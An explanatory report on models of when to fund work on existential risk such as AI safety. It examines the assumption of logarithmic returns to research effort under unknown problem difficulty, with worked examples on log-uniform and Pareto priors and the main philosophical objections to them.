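# Logarithmic returns to research effort in models of when to work on existential risk

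## What timing models ask and why the returns curve matters

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Work to reduce such risks goes on for decades, and the people who fund or do it have to decide when to put the effort in. A timing model describes that decision in simplified mathematical terms. It includes a problem that somebody must solve before a danger arrives, a limited supply of labour or money, and some beliefs about when the danger will come.

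Every timing model also needs an assumption about how much extra work raises the chance of solving the problem, and this assumption can reverse the model's conclusion about when to work. A common one is that the chance rises with the logarithm of the total effort put into the problem, so that going from 100 researcher-years to 200 adds as much chance as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The usual defence is that nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten.

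A group with enough money to employ twenty researchers on the safety of advanced AI could hire them now, or it could invest the money, train people and do the research nearer the deadline. The deadline here is the arrival of AI powerful enough to transform the world, by which time someone must have solved the safety problem. The group also has to choose which deadline to prepare for, and this affects what research it should do. For example, Kumar (2016) suggests in *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt* that with five years left, researchers might stick to essentials such as making AI systems more transparent, while with thirty they could do more theoretical work.

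The group can't find out the date in advance. In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay, the philosopher Toby Ord gives 2038 as his median year for transformative AI, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years. Someone with beliefs like these has to weigh early deadlines against late ones. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) splits this weighing into two parts: the probability of each scenario and the impact a strategy would have in that scenario. The impact depends on how much good an extra year of work does on top of all the other work people will have done by then.

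### Difficulty as a threshold

The cumulative effort on a problem, E, is all the research done on it up to some date, measured in researcher-years or dollars. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed in the 2014 essay *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* that each problem has a difficulty, D, such that D units of effort solve it completely and anything less achieves nothing. The graph of success against effort, drawn in hindsight (ex post), is therefore a single step at D. Nobody knows D in advance (ex ante), but averaging over its possible values gives a smoothly rising curve. This returns curve shows the chance of having solved the problem as a function of cumulative effort. Its slope is the marginal return, the extra chance of success from one more unit of effort.

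Cotton-Barratt had one-off problems in mind, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values. The model doesn't suit a task like giving every child a laptop, which is hard but has a fairly predictable cost. A fixed threshold is a simplification even for one-off problems, since researchers aren't interchangeable and some get lucky, but Cotton-Barratt expected neither complication to matter much. The omission of partial solutions seems more of a problem, because a safety method that works on most AI systems is presumably worth something, and the threshold model assigns it no value.

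### A returns curve is a belief about difficulty

Given a threshold, effort E solves the problem exactly when D is no greater than E. So:

chance of success with effort E = P(D ≤ E) = F(E)

marginal return at E = F′(E) = f(E)

F is the cumulative probability distribution of difficulty, and f is its density. The returns curve is the same function as F, so any claim about returns is also a claim about how hard the problem might be, and vice versa.

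An example with invented figures may help. Ana thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a problem needs less than 100 researcher-years, and gives the same one in five to each of 100–200, 200–400, 400–800 and more than 800. Within each of the bounded bands she spreads her belief evenly. Ben thinks the difficulty is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1,000. Their beliefs give these returns curves:

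| Cumulative effort (researcher-years) | Ana: chance of success | Ana: gain per researcher-year since the row above | Ben: chance of success | Ben: gain per researcher-year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | | 10% | |
| 200 | 40% | 0.2 points | 20% | 0.1 points |
| 400 | 60% | 0.1 points | 40% | 0.1 points |
| 800 | 80% | 0.05 points | 80% | 0.1 points |

Suppose the field will have done about 150 researcher-years of work by an early deadline, or about 600 by a late one. For Ana, an extra researcher-year adds 0.2 percentage points in the early case and 0.05 in the late one. Other things equal, she should prepare for the early deadline unless the late one is more than four times as likely. For Ben, an extra researcher-year adds 0.1 points in either case, so he should prepare for the more likely deadline. They can therefore give opposite advice even if they agree on the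 size of the field and the probability of each deadline.

Ana's stated beliefs imply logarithmic returns from 100 researcher-years up to 800, the highest level they cover, because each doubling adds the same 20 points. Ben's imply constant returns. Both fit a general family in which the marginal return to effort E is proportional to E to the power −s. The steepness, s, is 1 for Ana and 0 for Ben. The late case in the example has four times the effort, so the early deadline's advantage is a factor of 4 to the power s, or 16 if s = 2.

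Ana's returns fall because she thinks the 600th researcher-year is less likely than the 150th to be the one that finishes the job. She spreads a fifth of her belief over the range of 400 researcher-years that contains the 600th, and another fifth over the range of only 100 that contains the 150th. Her beliefs don't imply that the later researcher-year is less skilful or less well aimed, and this kind of diminishing returns doesn't depend on researchers doing the easiest work first.

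Returns don't always diminish. Someone who expects the problem's difficulty to be near 500, and would be surprised by 300 or 800, has an S-shaped curve, with little gain at first, a steep rise around 500 and little gain after that. To them, an extra year of work is worth more in a field that will reach 500 than in one that will stop at 150. Anyone who thinks the problem may be impossible to solve has a curve that levels off below 100%.

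Failure also changes the curve. If 200 researcher-years go by without a solution, Ana must discard the 40% probability she had given to success within that effort and scale up the rest. The next 200 researcher-years then have a one-in-three chance of success (20 out of the remaining 60), up from one in five. But the scaling raises all her later marginal returns by the same factor, so the marginal return at 300 researcher-years relative to that at 600 doesn't change, provided the failure taught her nothing else about the problem.

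### Ord's reasons for working earlier or later

If everyone knows the deadline, only the total effort by that date matters in the threshold model. A researcher-year in 2027 adds exactly as much as one in 2035, so the returns curve by itself gives no reason to hurry or to wait. Those reasons must come from uncertainty about the deadline, or from a year of labour being worth more at one time than at another.

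Ord had set out the second kind of reason in July 2014, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. One consideration he gave in favour of waiting was what he called nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see its form, its likelihood and the best ways to tackle it. His example is a person who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer, then learns that another risk mattered more, that policy was the better approach, or that mainstream AI researchers were going to do the work anyway. She made no mistake given what she knew, but she would have achieved more by working later.

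Ord weighed this against considerations that favour early work. Course setting is work that redirects a larger effort, and a correction helps more the sooner it comes. Self-improvement covers education, better organisation and other lasting gains in capacity that are easy to maintain. Growth means using labour now to get more labour later, by investing money or by recruiting people who go on to recruit others. Ord thought an hour of early movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work. He also warned that growth levels off once a movement has reached the people most open to it, and that fast growth can change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

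The remaining consideration is serial depth. Some research may need a long chain of stages that extra staff can't shorten, just as builders can't put up the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth. Ord was least sure of this consideration. The business examples he knew of suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most, which gives little reason to start decades ahead.

Ord advised doing general-purpose work first (course setting, building skills, money and influence) and leaving most research on specific risks for later. Money and influence remain useful whatever the threat turns out to be. The advice depended on forecasts of the time. Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, and he put most of the risk 25 to 35 years away. He allowed for some early research to find out whether a risk was credible, to win academic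 respectability for the subject, and to give the movement something concrete to show, without which it would be hard to sustain.

Ord's essay presents its considerations qualitatively and contains no quantitative returns curve, though he wrote that quantitative models might bring big gains. Nearsightedness and growth change how much useful effort a year of labour contributes, but only a returns curve can convert that effort into a chance of success. For example, a reader replied the day after the essay appeared that AI might arrive in 10 years or in 50, and that since most safety research would probably happen after the first 20, a person working now could supply a larger share of the total if AI came early. That is true, but a larger share is worth more only if returns diminish, and under Ben's beliefs it is worth nothing extra.

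### How the logarithmic curve entered the models

Economists had been modelling research projects with an uncertain effort requirement since the 1970s, so treating difficulty as unknown was not new in 2014. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had formulated a law of logarithmic returns for science, reprinted as *The Law of Logarithmic Returns* (2009) in a reader on his work. Closer to the subject, Fallenstein and Mennen had proposed a Pareto distribution for the difficulty of building general-purpose AI, in which the chance that difficulty exceeds E falls as a power of E.

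Cotton-Barratt applied the idea to choosing between causes in a July 2014 Oxford lecture, *Prioritising under uncertainty*, and a series of essays. He assumed that we know very little about how difficult a single problem is, so its difficulty is equally likely to fall in each factor-of-ten range, and derived approximately logarithmic returns. In another essay in the series, he extended the claim to whole fields of research and argued that their returns should look logarithmic even after the fact.

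He then used the curve on a question of timing. Cotton-Barratt's essay on cost-effectiveness compares spending a dollar on research today with investing it for a year and spending it then. Research today brings an extra chance k/E of having the solution a year sooner, where k is a constant that reflects how tractable the problem is. Waiting earns interest at rate i. If a year's use of the solution is worth B, the two options balance when

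kB/E = i, or E = kB/i.

With k at 1/15 and interest at 3%, total spending to date should be about 2.2 times B. It is better to do more research now if spending is below that level, and to wait if it is above. This problem has no deadline, so solving it late only means losing some years of benefit. But a solution to an existential risk is useless if it arrives after the danger.

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) took up Ord's question and introduced a deadline. It compared work aimed at early AI with work aimed at late AI, using a factor for nearsightedness and a marginal return proportional to 1/E, where E is now all the effort the problem will receive before its deadline. Cotton-Barratt thought the results weakly supported a greater focus on early scenarios. In the last paragraph of the appendix, he added that the logarithmic assumption "was doing quite a bit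 of work in these models", and that returns diminishing at a different rate could change the conclusions substantially.

Later modellers made other choices. Dickens (2021), in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, gave the required amount of safety spending a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. This allows for the median estimate being wrong by a factor of ten but makes errors of several factors of ten very unlikely. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, made success an S-shaped function of preparedness, which combines research with influence over AI developers. In their model, a funder who starts with more money should spend a larger fraction of it each year. They attribute this mainly to the S-shape, since a rich funder can spend enough to reach the steep middle of the curve right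 away, while a poor one does better to save until it can.

Economists are still studying the question. Wu's *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) examines how uncertainty about a problem's difficulty affects the way people try to solve it. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models an AI company that must keep the monthly hazard of catastrophe under a cap without delaying development by more than a year. In the model, safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, and each fixed addition to the stock halves the hazard. In Gan's main scenario, the company needs about 5.8 halvings, each taking 2.9 months if all its computing power goes to safety. But the 2.9-month figure depends on the productivity of safety research, which Gan describes as a "number that nobody knows". Uncertainty about productivity is much like uncertainty about difficulty, since research that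 is half as productive takes twice as long to give the same protection.

Defenders of the logarithmic curve argue that anyone who can't estimate a problem's difficulty to within a factor of ten is more or less committed to the curve, at least over the middle of the plausible range. The main reply is that people often know more than that. They may be sure that no quick solution exists, or know of a slow method that would certainly work, and in either case the expected returns are no longer logarithmic. There is a separate empirical dispute about whether real fields of research have shown logarithmic returns. People who accept the curve can still disagree about whether it favours early deadlines strongly enough to outweigh their lower probability, how much nearsightedness should count against early work, and how the calculation changes if AI systems end up doing most of the research shortly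 before the deadline.

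## The case for logarithmic returns when a problem's difficulty is unknown

Cotton-Barratt's 2014 argument is about one-off problems, for which people have no record of similar tasks to help them estimate the effort needed. One of his examples is a first proof of the Goldbach conjecture. Splitting such a problem into parts may not improve the estimate much, because one part can hold nearly all the difficulty, and quick progress on the others is then only weak evidence of how hard the whole problem is.

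### From a wide range to a flat curve

Cotton-Barratt proposed a test for whether someone is uncertain enough about a problem's difficulty for the argument to apply. They should not put more than 30% of their probability between X and 10X for any difficulty X. The 30% limit is adjustable, and a lower limit means they must be more uncertain.

If someone passes the test, their belief about the problem's difficulty can be plotted on a logarithmic scale, where the step from 10 to 100 researcher-years is as wide as the step from 100 to 1,000. Cotton-Barratt expected this curve to be fairly smooth, because high uncertainty blurs any sharp features. He also expected it to have a single peak, unless the person had distinct methods of solving the problem in mind. Passing the test rules out a narrow peak. Because a broad, smooth curve is nearly level over any short stretch, he treated it as level within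 a range. This gives a log-uniform prior, a belief (held before any work starts) that difficulty is equally likely to fall in each factor-of-ten band of the range. He granted that the approximation is crude, but in the middle of the curve he drew as an illustration, it was never wrong by much more than a factor of two.

The smoothness assumption matters as much as the test does. The following example extends the published argument and uses invented figures. Suppose a researcher knows of four routes to a solution, which would take 10, 200, 4,000 and 80,000 researcher-years, and gives each a 25% chance of being the shortest that works. No factor-of-ten band contains two of these figures, so the researcher passes the test. But the returns curve rises in four sudden jumps, and an extra researcher-year after the first 1,000 adds nothing to the chance of success.

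The approximation does much better with a smooth curve. This report's own calculation uses a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, with a median of 1,000 researcher-years. The factor-of-ten band with the most probability is centred on the median, and it holds exactly 30% when the standard deviation is about 1.3 factors of ten, since 30% of a bell curve lies within 0.385 standard deviations of its centre and 0.5/0.385 = 1.3. At 100 or 10,000 researcher-years, the curve's height is exp(−1/(2 × 1.3²)), or 74%, of its peak. Under exactly logarithmic returns, the marginal return falls by a factor of 10 whenever effort rises tenfold. Under the bell curve, it falls by a factor of 10 × 0.74, or about 7.4, between 100 and 1,000 researcher-years, and by 10/0.74, or about 13, between 1,000 and 10,000. Both are close enough to 10 for most purposes. Between 10,000 and 100,000 it falls by a factor of about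 24, so the approximation is poor in the upper tail.

### The formulas, and an example

Let x be the smallest plausible difficulty and y the largest. On a natural-logarithm scale, the range has width

w = ln y − ln x = ln(y/x).

The probability lies evenly along this width, so each unit of width holds 1/w of it. Effort z covers the part of the range from x to z, which has width ln(z/x). Therefore:

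chance of success by effort z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Doubling z adds ln 2 to the numerator wherever z started, so every doubling inside the range adds the same chance, ln 2/w. The marginal return is the slope of this curve:

marginal return at z = 1/(zw)

If effort z has failed, all the probability must fit into the remaining width, ln(y/z). Each unit of width now holds 1/ln(y/z) instead of 1/w, and so:

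marginal return at z, given failure so far = 1/(z ln(y/z))

To illustrate these results with figures invented for this report, suppose the difficulty lies between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years. There is a 25% chance that it falls in each of the four factors of ten, so the belief passes the test, and w = ln(10,000) = 9.21. Each doubling of effort adds 0.693/9.21, or about 7.5 percentage points, to the chance of success. By 100 researcher-years, that chance is ln(10)/ln(10,000), or 25%. The marginal return there is 1/(100 × 9.21), or 0.109 percentage points per researcher-year. If the problem is still unsolved at 100 researcher-years, the marginal return rises to 1/(100 × ln 1,000) = 1/(100 × 6.91), or 0.145 points. The rest of the table repeats these calculations for higher levels of effort.

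| Cumulative effort (researcher-years) | Chance of success by then | Marginal return, judged before any work | Marginal return, if still unsolved at this level | Chance that the next doubling succeeds, if still unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | 0.109 points | 0.145 points | 10% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.0109 points | 0.0217 points | 15% |
| 10,000 | 75% | 0.00109 points | 0.00434 points | 30% |

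In the column for a problem that is still unsolved, the figures fall by a factor of 6.7 between 100 and 1,000 researcher-years, from 0.145 to 0.0217. That factor understates the advantage of an early deadline over a late one, because each figure is conditional on the problem being unsolved at a different moment. As in Ana's case, failure leaves the ratio between later marginal returns unchanged if both are judged at the same moment. Someone planning at 100 researcher-years therefore has to multiply the 0.0217 by the chance that a problem unsolved at 100 is also unsolved at 1,000, which is 50/75, or two thirds. The result is 0.0145, which makes the early advantage a factor of 10 again.

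In the last column, the next doubling becomes more likely to succeed the longer people fail, and it is certain to succeed at 50,000 researcher-years. This odd result comes from the approximation's hard upper limit of 100,000. Someone who actually held a belief of this kind would presumably start to doubt the limit after 50,000 researcher-years without success.

### The Pareto model

Another derivation starts from complete ignorance and needs no upper limit. If people know nothing about the scale of the problem, then (the reasoning goes) their belief should have no built-in scale. Having failed for E researcher-years, they should think the chance of needing more than k times E depends on k alone, whether E is 10 or 10,000. Call this chance g(k). Getting from E to 6E without success means getting from E to 2E and then from 2E to three times that, so g(6) = g(2) × g(3), and likewise for any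 other pair of factors. Among functions that fall smoothly, only powers have this property:

chance that difficulty exceeds kE, given failure up to E = k^(−α)

This is the Pareto distribution, whose shape parameter α sets how quickly the chance of continued failure falls. If the problem is still unsolved at z, the marginal return is α/z.

Cotton-Barratt credited the model to Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), who had used it in *Predicting AGI* to forecast when researchers would see a clear path to general-purpose AI. They compared this stage to a plane starting to taxi towards the runway. *New Paper* (2013), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives their practical conclusion that a Pareto distribution favours short-term strategies much more than a less skewed distribution with the same median would. Cotton-Barratt applied the Pareto distribution to the difficulty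 of any poorly understood problem. He noted that its marginal return, α/z, has the same factor of 1/z as the log-uniform formula, and said the two results were broadly in line.

That is right for someone deciding whether to go on working at z, but the agreement is weaker for someone choosing between deadlines in advance. The expression α/z is conditional on failure up to z, like the 0.0217 in the table. A planner who stands at E₀ has to multiply it by the chance of still being unsuccessful at z, which is (E₀/z)^α. This gives

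marginal return at z, judged from E₀ = αE₀^α / z^(1+α).

The steepness is therefore 1 + α. Returns are close to logarithmic if α is small, but with α = 1 marginal returns fall with the square of effort. The next table (own calculation) compares the log-uniform example with two Pareto distributions, for people who have spent 10 researcher-years without success. In the Pareto rows, the chance of success by effort E is 1 − (10/E)^α, and the last column is 10^(1+α).

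| Belief at 10 researcher-years | Solved by 100 | Solved by 1,000 | Solved by 10,000 | Marginal return at 100 divided by that at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform, up to 100,000 | 25% | 50% | 75% | 10 |
| Pareto, α = 0.15 | 29% | 50% | 65% | 14 |
| Pareto, α = 1 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 100 |

Much therefore depends on α, and the arguments from ignorance give different values for it, though several favour α = 1. In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) studies why things that have lasted a long time often go on to last longer. The same mathematics applies here if we replace time with effort and death with solution. Ord recounts an argument by the astrophysicist Richard Gott, which starts from a log-uniform prior over all scales, with density proportional to 1/t. Gott then supposes that we observe the thing at a random moment of its life. Any particular current age is less likely in a longer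 life, which has more moments to choose from, so the weight on each possible lifespan t is multiplied by another 1/t. The density becomes proportional to 1/t², which is a Pareto distribution with α = 1.

Gott's additional step is doubtful for research because it assumes that the work done so far is a random draw from all the work the problem will need. A funder who picked the problem because few people had worked on it has no reason to assume this. Without the step, the prior stays at 1/t.

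Ord derives α = 1 in another way that doesn't rely on a random moment. Suppose that each researcher-year has the same chance k of solving the problem, but nobody knows k, and any value from 0 up to some maximum K is equally likely. Averaging over k gives

chance of failure up to E = (1 − e^(−KE)) / (KE),

which is close to 1/(KE) once E is large. The problem isn't getting any easier or harder in this model. But each failure is evidence that k is low, and so the expected chance of success per researcher-year declines. The result is also some support for Cotton-Barratt's view that luck makes little difference to the threshold model, since here success is pure luck at a fixed rate and the curve still has a power-law tail.

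The trouble is the choice to spread belief evenly over k. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of success on the next trial after S successes in T trials is (S + 1)/(T + 2). Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, show that the result depends on the unit of time. In their example, a region has had no earthquakes for a decade. A seismologist who counts the decade as a single trial finds a 2/3 chance that the next decade will also be quiet, while a colleague who counts ten one-year trials finds 11/21. To remove this dependence, Sevilla and Erdil put a log-uniform prior on the rate of events. After S events in time T, the chance of none in a further time t is then (1 + t/T)^(−S).

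If there have been no successes yet, S is zero and this formula gives a 100% chance that there never will be any. Sevilla and Erdil call this result absurd and recommend adding one "virtual success" to the count. In terms of effort, their formula is the Pareto distribution with α equal to the number of virtual successes, so their recommendation gives α = 1. As that number falls toward zero, the distribution approaches log-uniform.

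Ord also describes a model by the writer Nassim Taleb in which something's health drifts up and down at random until it hits zero, which gives α = 1/2. With α at 0, 1/2 or 1, the steepness is 1, 1.5 or 2. Cotton-Barratt thought it hard to settle α by pure reasoning and suggested estimating it from a broad class of problems that people have solved. He also thought people would find it easier to give a sensible width for a range than a value for α. The α = 1 row of the table supports this. Few people who had put ten researcher-years into a mysterious problem would give it a 90% chance of being solved within the next ninety, but α = 1 implies that chance.

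### Limits, impossibility and the near future

A log-uniform prior can't cover all scales. There are infinitely many factor-of-ten bands between zero and infinity, so if each got the same positive probability, the total would be infinite. Statisticians call such a prior improper. Cotton-Barratt replied by claiming only that the true curve is roughly level locally. That is enough to compare two deadlines, provided the effort spent by each deadline falls on the level part.

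A modeller still has to choose the ends of the range. In the worked example, raising the upper limit from 100,000 to 10 million researcher-years increases w from 9.21 to ln(1,000,000) = 13.8 (own calculation). A doubling then adds 5 points instead of 7.5, and the marginal return at 100 drops from 0.109 to 0.072. This matters to a funder comparing this problem with another. But the marginal return at 1,000 drops in the same proportion, so the early advantage is still 10. The ends affect timing only if one of them falls between or close to the two levels of effort. For example, if nothing under 500 researcher-years could work, extra work for a deadline that arrives at 100 is worth nothing.

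The mean difficulty is much more sensitive to the upper limit than the median is. In the example, the mean is (y − x)/w = 99,990/9.21, or about 10,900 researcher-years, and the median is 1,000. With the higher limit, the mean is about 724,000 and the median 10,000. For a Pareto distribution with α at or below 1, the mean is infinite. Ord warns that the average in such cases depends entirely on possibilities far beyond any data, and he is more comfortable with medians. An estimate of the expected effort needed to solve the problem is therefore close to useless here, but the chance of solving it by a given date is fairly stable.

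The problem may also be impossible. Both models assume that enough effort will eventually succeed, which Cotton-Barratt acknowledged is sometimes false. Multiplying the whole curve by p, the probability that the problem has a solution, accounts for this. It shrinks every marginal return by the same factor, so the comparison between deadlines doesn't change.

If a problem may have no solution, long failure raises the marginal return to research less than the simple formula implies. With p = 80% in the worked example (own calculation), after 1,000 researcher-years without success, the possibility that the problem has a solution but needs more work has weight 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the possibility that it has none has weight 0.2. The chance that it has a solution is now 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, so the marginal return is two thirds of the earlier 0.0217, or 0.0145 points. If p is low enough, long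 failure will hardly raise the marginal return at all.

A more troublesome objection is that people can often see that a solution isn't imminent. The formulas assign the highest marginal return to the next unit of effort, but as Cotton-Barratt points out, an extra $100 spent on fusion today has almost no chance of producing a working reactor today. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* raises a similar objection to Laplace's rule. The rule gives an unprecedented event a 50% chance on the first trial, so it usually overestimates the probability of such events. The essay recommends using common sense or the record of comparable cases to choose a lower starting probability.

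Cotton-Barratt answered that the decision depends on the counterfactual effect of the $100, and that the range of effort in which success is ruled out has little influence on that effect. In the threshold model, only the total effort by the deadline matters, so the value of extra work today depends on the slope of the curve at that total, not at today's. Suppose the field in the example has done 100 researcher-years of work and everyone is sure that it won't succeed before 200. The chance that difficulty exceeds 100 was 75%, and the chance that it exceeds 200 was 67.5%. Ruling out difficulties between 100 and 200 raises all later marginal returns by a factor of 75/67.5, or 11%, and doesn't change their ratios (own calculation).

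Other forecasters have handled the same difficulty by moving the starting point. Fallenstein and Mennen's variable allows for this, since a clear path to a goal could appear at any time even if reaching the goal would take years more. Tom Davidson's report *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, published by the funder Coefficient Giving, bases its forecast on the history of failed attempts to develop general-purpose AI. He notes that the framework can accommodate someone who is sure it won't arrive within six years but has no idea after that.

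These replies work if the ruled-out part of the range is short compared with the whole. Someone who can see that the problem needs at least 10,000 researcher-years, and who thought it could need at most 100,000, has all their probability within a single factor of ten, so they fail the 30% test badly. Knowing the problem's structure can also concentrate probability this way, as when most of the work on a vaccine is a predictable series of trials.

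### Can ignorance justify a prior?

Philosophers have objected for more than a century to deriving probabilities from a lack of knowledge. They usually target the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities that people have no reason to distinguish. Van Fraassen (1989), in the chapter *Indifference*, illustrates the problem with a factory that makes iron cubes with edges up to 2 cm long. If every edge length is equally likely, the chance that the next cube has an edge shorter than 1 cm is 1/2. But the cubes also have face areas of up to 4 square cm and volumes of up to 8 cubic cm. If every face area is equally likely, the chance is 1/4, and if every volume is equally likely, it is 1/8.

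Research difficulty has the same ambiguity. If it lies between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years, as before, the chance of success by 100 researcher-years depends on which quantity we are indifferent over (own calculation). Indifference over difficulty itself gives 90/99,990, or 0.09%, while indifference over its logarithm gives 25%. We could also be indifferent over productivity, the fraction of the problem that one researcher-year solves, which lies between 0.00001 and 0.1. That gives (0.1 − 0.01)/(0.1 − 0.00001), or 90%. The corresponding returns curves have a steepness of 0, 1 and 2. Timing models need this steepness as an input, but it depends on the choice of quantity, and ignorance alone gives no guidance on that choice.

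An advantage of the logarithmic choice is that it gives the same 25% whether people count researcher-years or researcher-days, and whether they think about difficulty or productivity. Van Fraassen explains that a log-uniform distribution is the only one unaffected by a change of units, and that it resolves the puzzle of the cubes, as long as the range excludes zero. The statistician Harold Jeffreys recommended a prior of this form for unknown positive quantities. According to Kass and Wasserman's *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules* (1996), his main justification was that raising the quantity to any power leaves the form of the prior unchanged.

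But van Fraassen also describes a case, from the philosopher Peter Milne, where this solution fails. A glass holds 10 cc of wine and water, with at least 1 cc of each. A log-uniform prior on the proportion of water gives a 27% chance that at least half the liquid is water, while a log-uniform prior on the ratio of wine to water gives 50%. A log-uniform prior stays log-uniform when the quantity is multiplied by a constant or raised to a power, but converting the proportion to the ratio also involves addition.

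This objection applies to research, because the difficulties of the parts of a problem add up. Suppose a solution needs two discoveries, each with an independent, log-uniform difficulty between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years (own calculation). The total is at most twice the larger difficulty, so it is below E roughly when both parts are. The chance of success by E is then approximately the square of the chance for one part: 6% by 100 researcher-years, 25% by 1,000, 56% by 10,000 and nearly 100% by 100,000. Successive factors of ten add 6, 19, 31 and 44 percentage points, whereas a log-uniform belief about the whole would add 25 each time. Marginal returns therefore fall more slowly than 1/E, which weakens the case for preparing for early deadlines. A person can't consistently hold log-uniform beliefs about both the parts and the whole, so it matters which of them they are unsure about. People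 can detect the conflict with Cotton-Barratt's test, but only if they apply it to the total, where the top factor of ten holds 44% of the probability.

Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, challenges the appeal to units. The physicist E. T. Jaynes had derived the 1/t prior by imagining two completely ignorant people who measure the same quantity in different units. He argued that their states of knowledge are the same, so their distributions must be too. Norton replies that their states of knowledge differ because both people know how their units relate. If one measures in minutes and the other in seconds, both know that the first number will be sixty times smaller. Norton also shows that great ignorance implies many such symmetries at once, and that no probability distribution can satisfy them all. He concludes that complete ignorance isn't a probability distribution and instead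 assigns the same degree of belief to every claim that could be true or false, including "difficulty is below 1,000" and "difficulty is below 10,000".

If that described a funder's state of mind, there would be no returns curve and no advice about timing. This objection weakens the Pareto derivation, which starts from knowing nothing about scale. Ord similarly notes that Gott's version depends on "knowing exactly nothing" and generally stops giving a power law once a person learns anything more. The locally level approximation is less vulnerable, because it starts with a person who already has a lowest and highest plausible difficulty in mind and does not strongly favor any band in the middle. Norton would call this partial ignorance, which he does not object to representing with probabilities.

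Kass and Wasserman raise a more practical worry about relying on standard priors when data are scarce. They report that Jeffreys came to see these priors as conventions, like weights and measures, rather than unique descriptions of ignorance. Conventions do little harm when there is plenty of data, because the data soon outweigh them. But with small samples, Kass and Wasserman write, it is "dangerous to put faith in any 'default' solution". They add that making an improper prior proper won't necessarily help, since a very spread-out proper prior tends to cause the same trouble.

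A timing model has only one observation, that the problem remains unsolved, which cancels out when a planner compares two deadlines. The early advantage of 10 in the worked example therefore comes entirely from the prior. A funder who wants to rely on that figure should go through the bands one at a time and ask whether 100 to 1,000 researcher-years seems as likely as 1,000 to 10,000. If the upper band seems twice as likely, the advantage is nearer 5.

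## The case for logarithmic returns across a field of many problems

For a single problem, the argument from ignorance makes returns logarithmic only ex ante, since ex post the benefit comes in one sudden step. Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* argues that in a field of many separate problems, the total benefit of the solutions found so far should rise roughly with the logarithm of effort ex post as well as ex ante. This claim is about how problems are distributed in the world, so people can test it against the history of research, which they can't do with a statement of ignorance about one problem.

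In the model, every problem has a difficulty and a benefit. The difficulties range fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude, and hard and easy problems are worth the same on average. The benefits must also not be too heavy-tailed, because a discovery worth far more than the next biggest would cause a large jump in the curve wherever researchers made it. Cotton-Barratt mainly had research fields in mind, though he thought lobbying for a set of related policies might qualify too. According to *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research*, an overview of his series, he also applied logarithmic returns to medical research as a whole.

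### The order in which researchers take the problems

Returns also depend on which problems people tackle first. Someone who knew the benefit and difficulty of every problem would start with the one that had the highest ratio of benefit to difficulty, while someone who knew nothing about them would have to work on all of them at once, with equal effort on each. Real researchers are somewhere in between, so Cotton-Barratt treated these two rules as limits. He also looked at an intermediate rule for people who know the difficulties but not the benefits, so they do the easiest problem first.

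The simplest case to follow is the one in which researchers solve the easiest problems first. Suppose a field has ten problems that take 10 researcher-years each, ten that take 100 and ten that take 1,000 (invented figures). Researchers finish the first ten after 100 researcher-years, the second ten after 1,100 and the last ten after 11,100. Each batch takes ten times as much work as the one before, but is worth about the same because benefit is unrelated to difficulty, so total benefit grows roughly with the logarithm of total effort.

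The example has the same number of problems at each level, and a smooth spread of difficulties doesn't guarantee that. If each level held twice as many problems as the one below, clearing it would take twenty times as much effort and bring twice the benefit, which gives a steepness of 1 − ln 2/ln 20, or about 0.77 (own calculation). The result would also change if benefit depended on difficulty. If it rose with the square root of difficulty, each tenfold increase in effort would bring √10 times the benefit, and the steepness would be 0.5. Cotton-Barratt granted that the simplest breakthroughs sometimes have the biggest benefits, and in that case returns diminish faster than logarithmically.

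For the parallel rule, Cotton-Barratt used a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems. The first has difficulty 1 and each later problem is 1.05 times as hard as the previous one, so the hardest has difficulty 125. Solving all of them takes 2,610 units of effort (his total of 2,484 leaves out the last problem). His counts for the parallel rule are in the third column below, and the other figures are this report's own calculations.

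| Total effort | Solved, easiest first | Solved, all in parallel | Cost of the next solution, easiest first | Cost of the next solution, all in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 49 | 16 | 10.9 | 8.7 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 58 | 49.6 | 33.9 |
| 2,000 | 94 | 81 | 98.1 | 47.1 |

Under exactly logarithmic returns, the cost of the next solution would double between 1,000 and 2,000 units. Under the easiest-first rule it comes very close to that. In parallel it rises by a factor of only 1.4, so the marginal return falls by 1.4 instead of 2. The reason is that every unsolved problem gets the same extra effort until the next one gives way:

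cost of the next solution = number of unsolved problems × gap in difficulty between the last one solved and the next

At 1,000 units this is 42 × 0.807, or 33.9, and at 2,000 it is 19 × 2.478, or 47.1. The gap triples, but the number of unsolved problems falls by more than half, so less effort goes to problems that are still far from a solution. When Cotton-Barratt extended the series to 200 problems, the marginal return fell by a factor of 1.9 over the same range. At 2,000 units researchers have solved only about a quarter of the 200 (own calculation), so they are not yet running out of problems.

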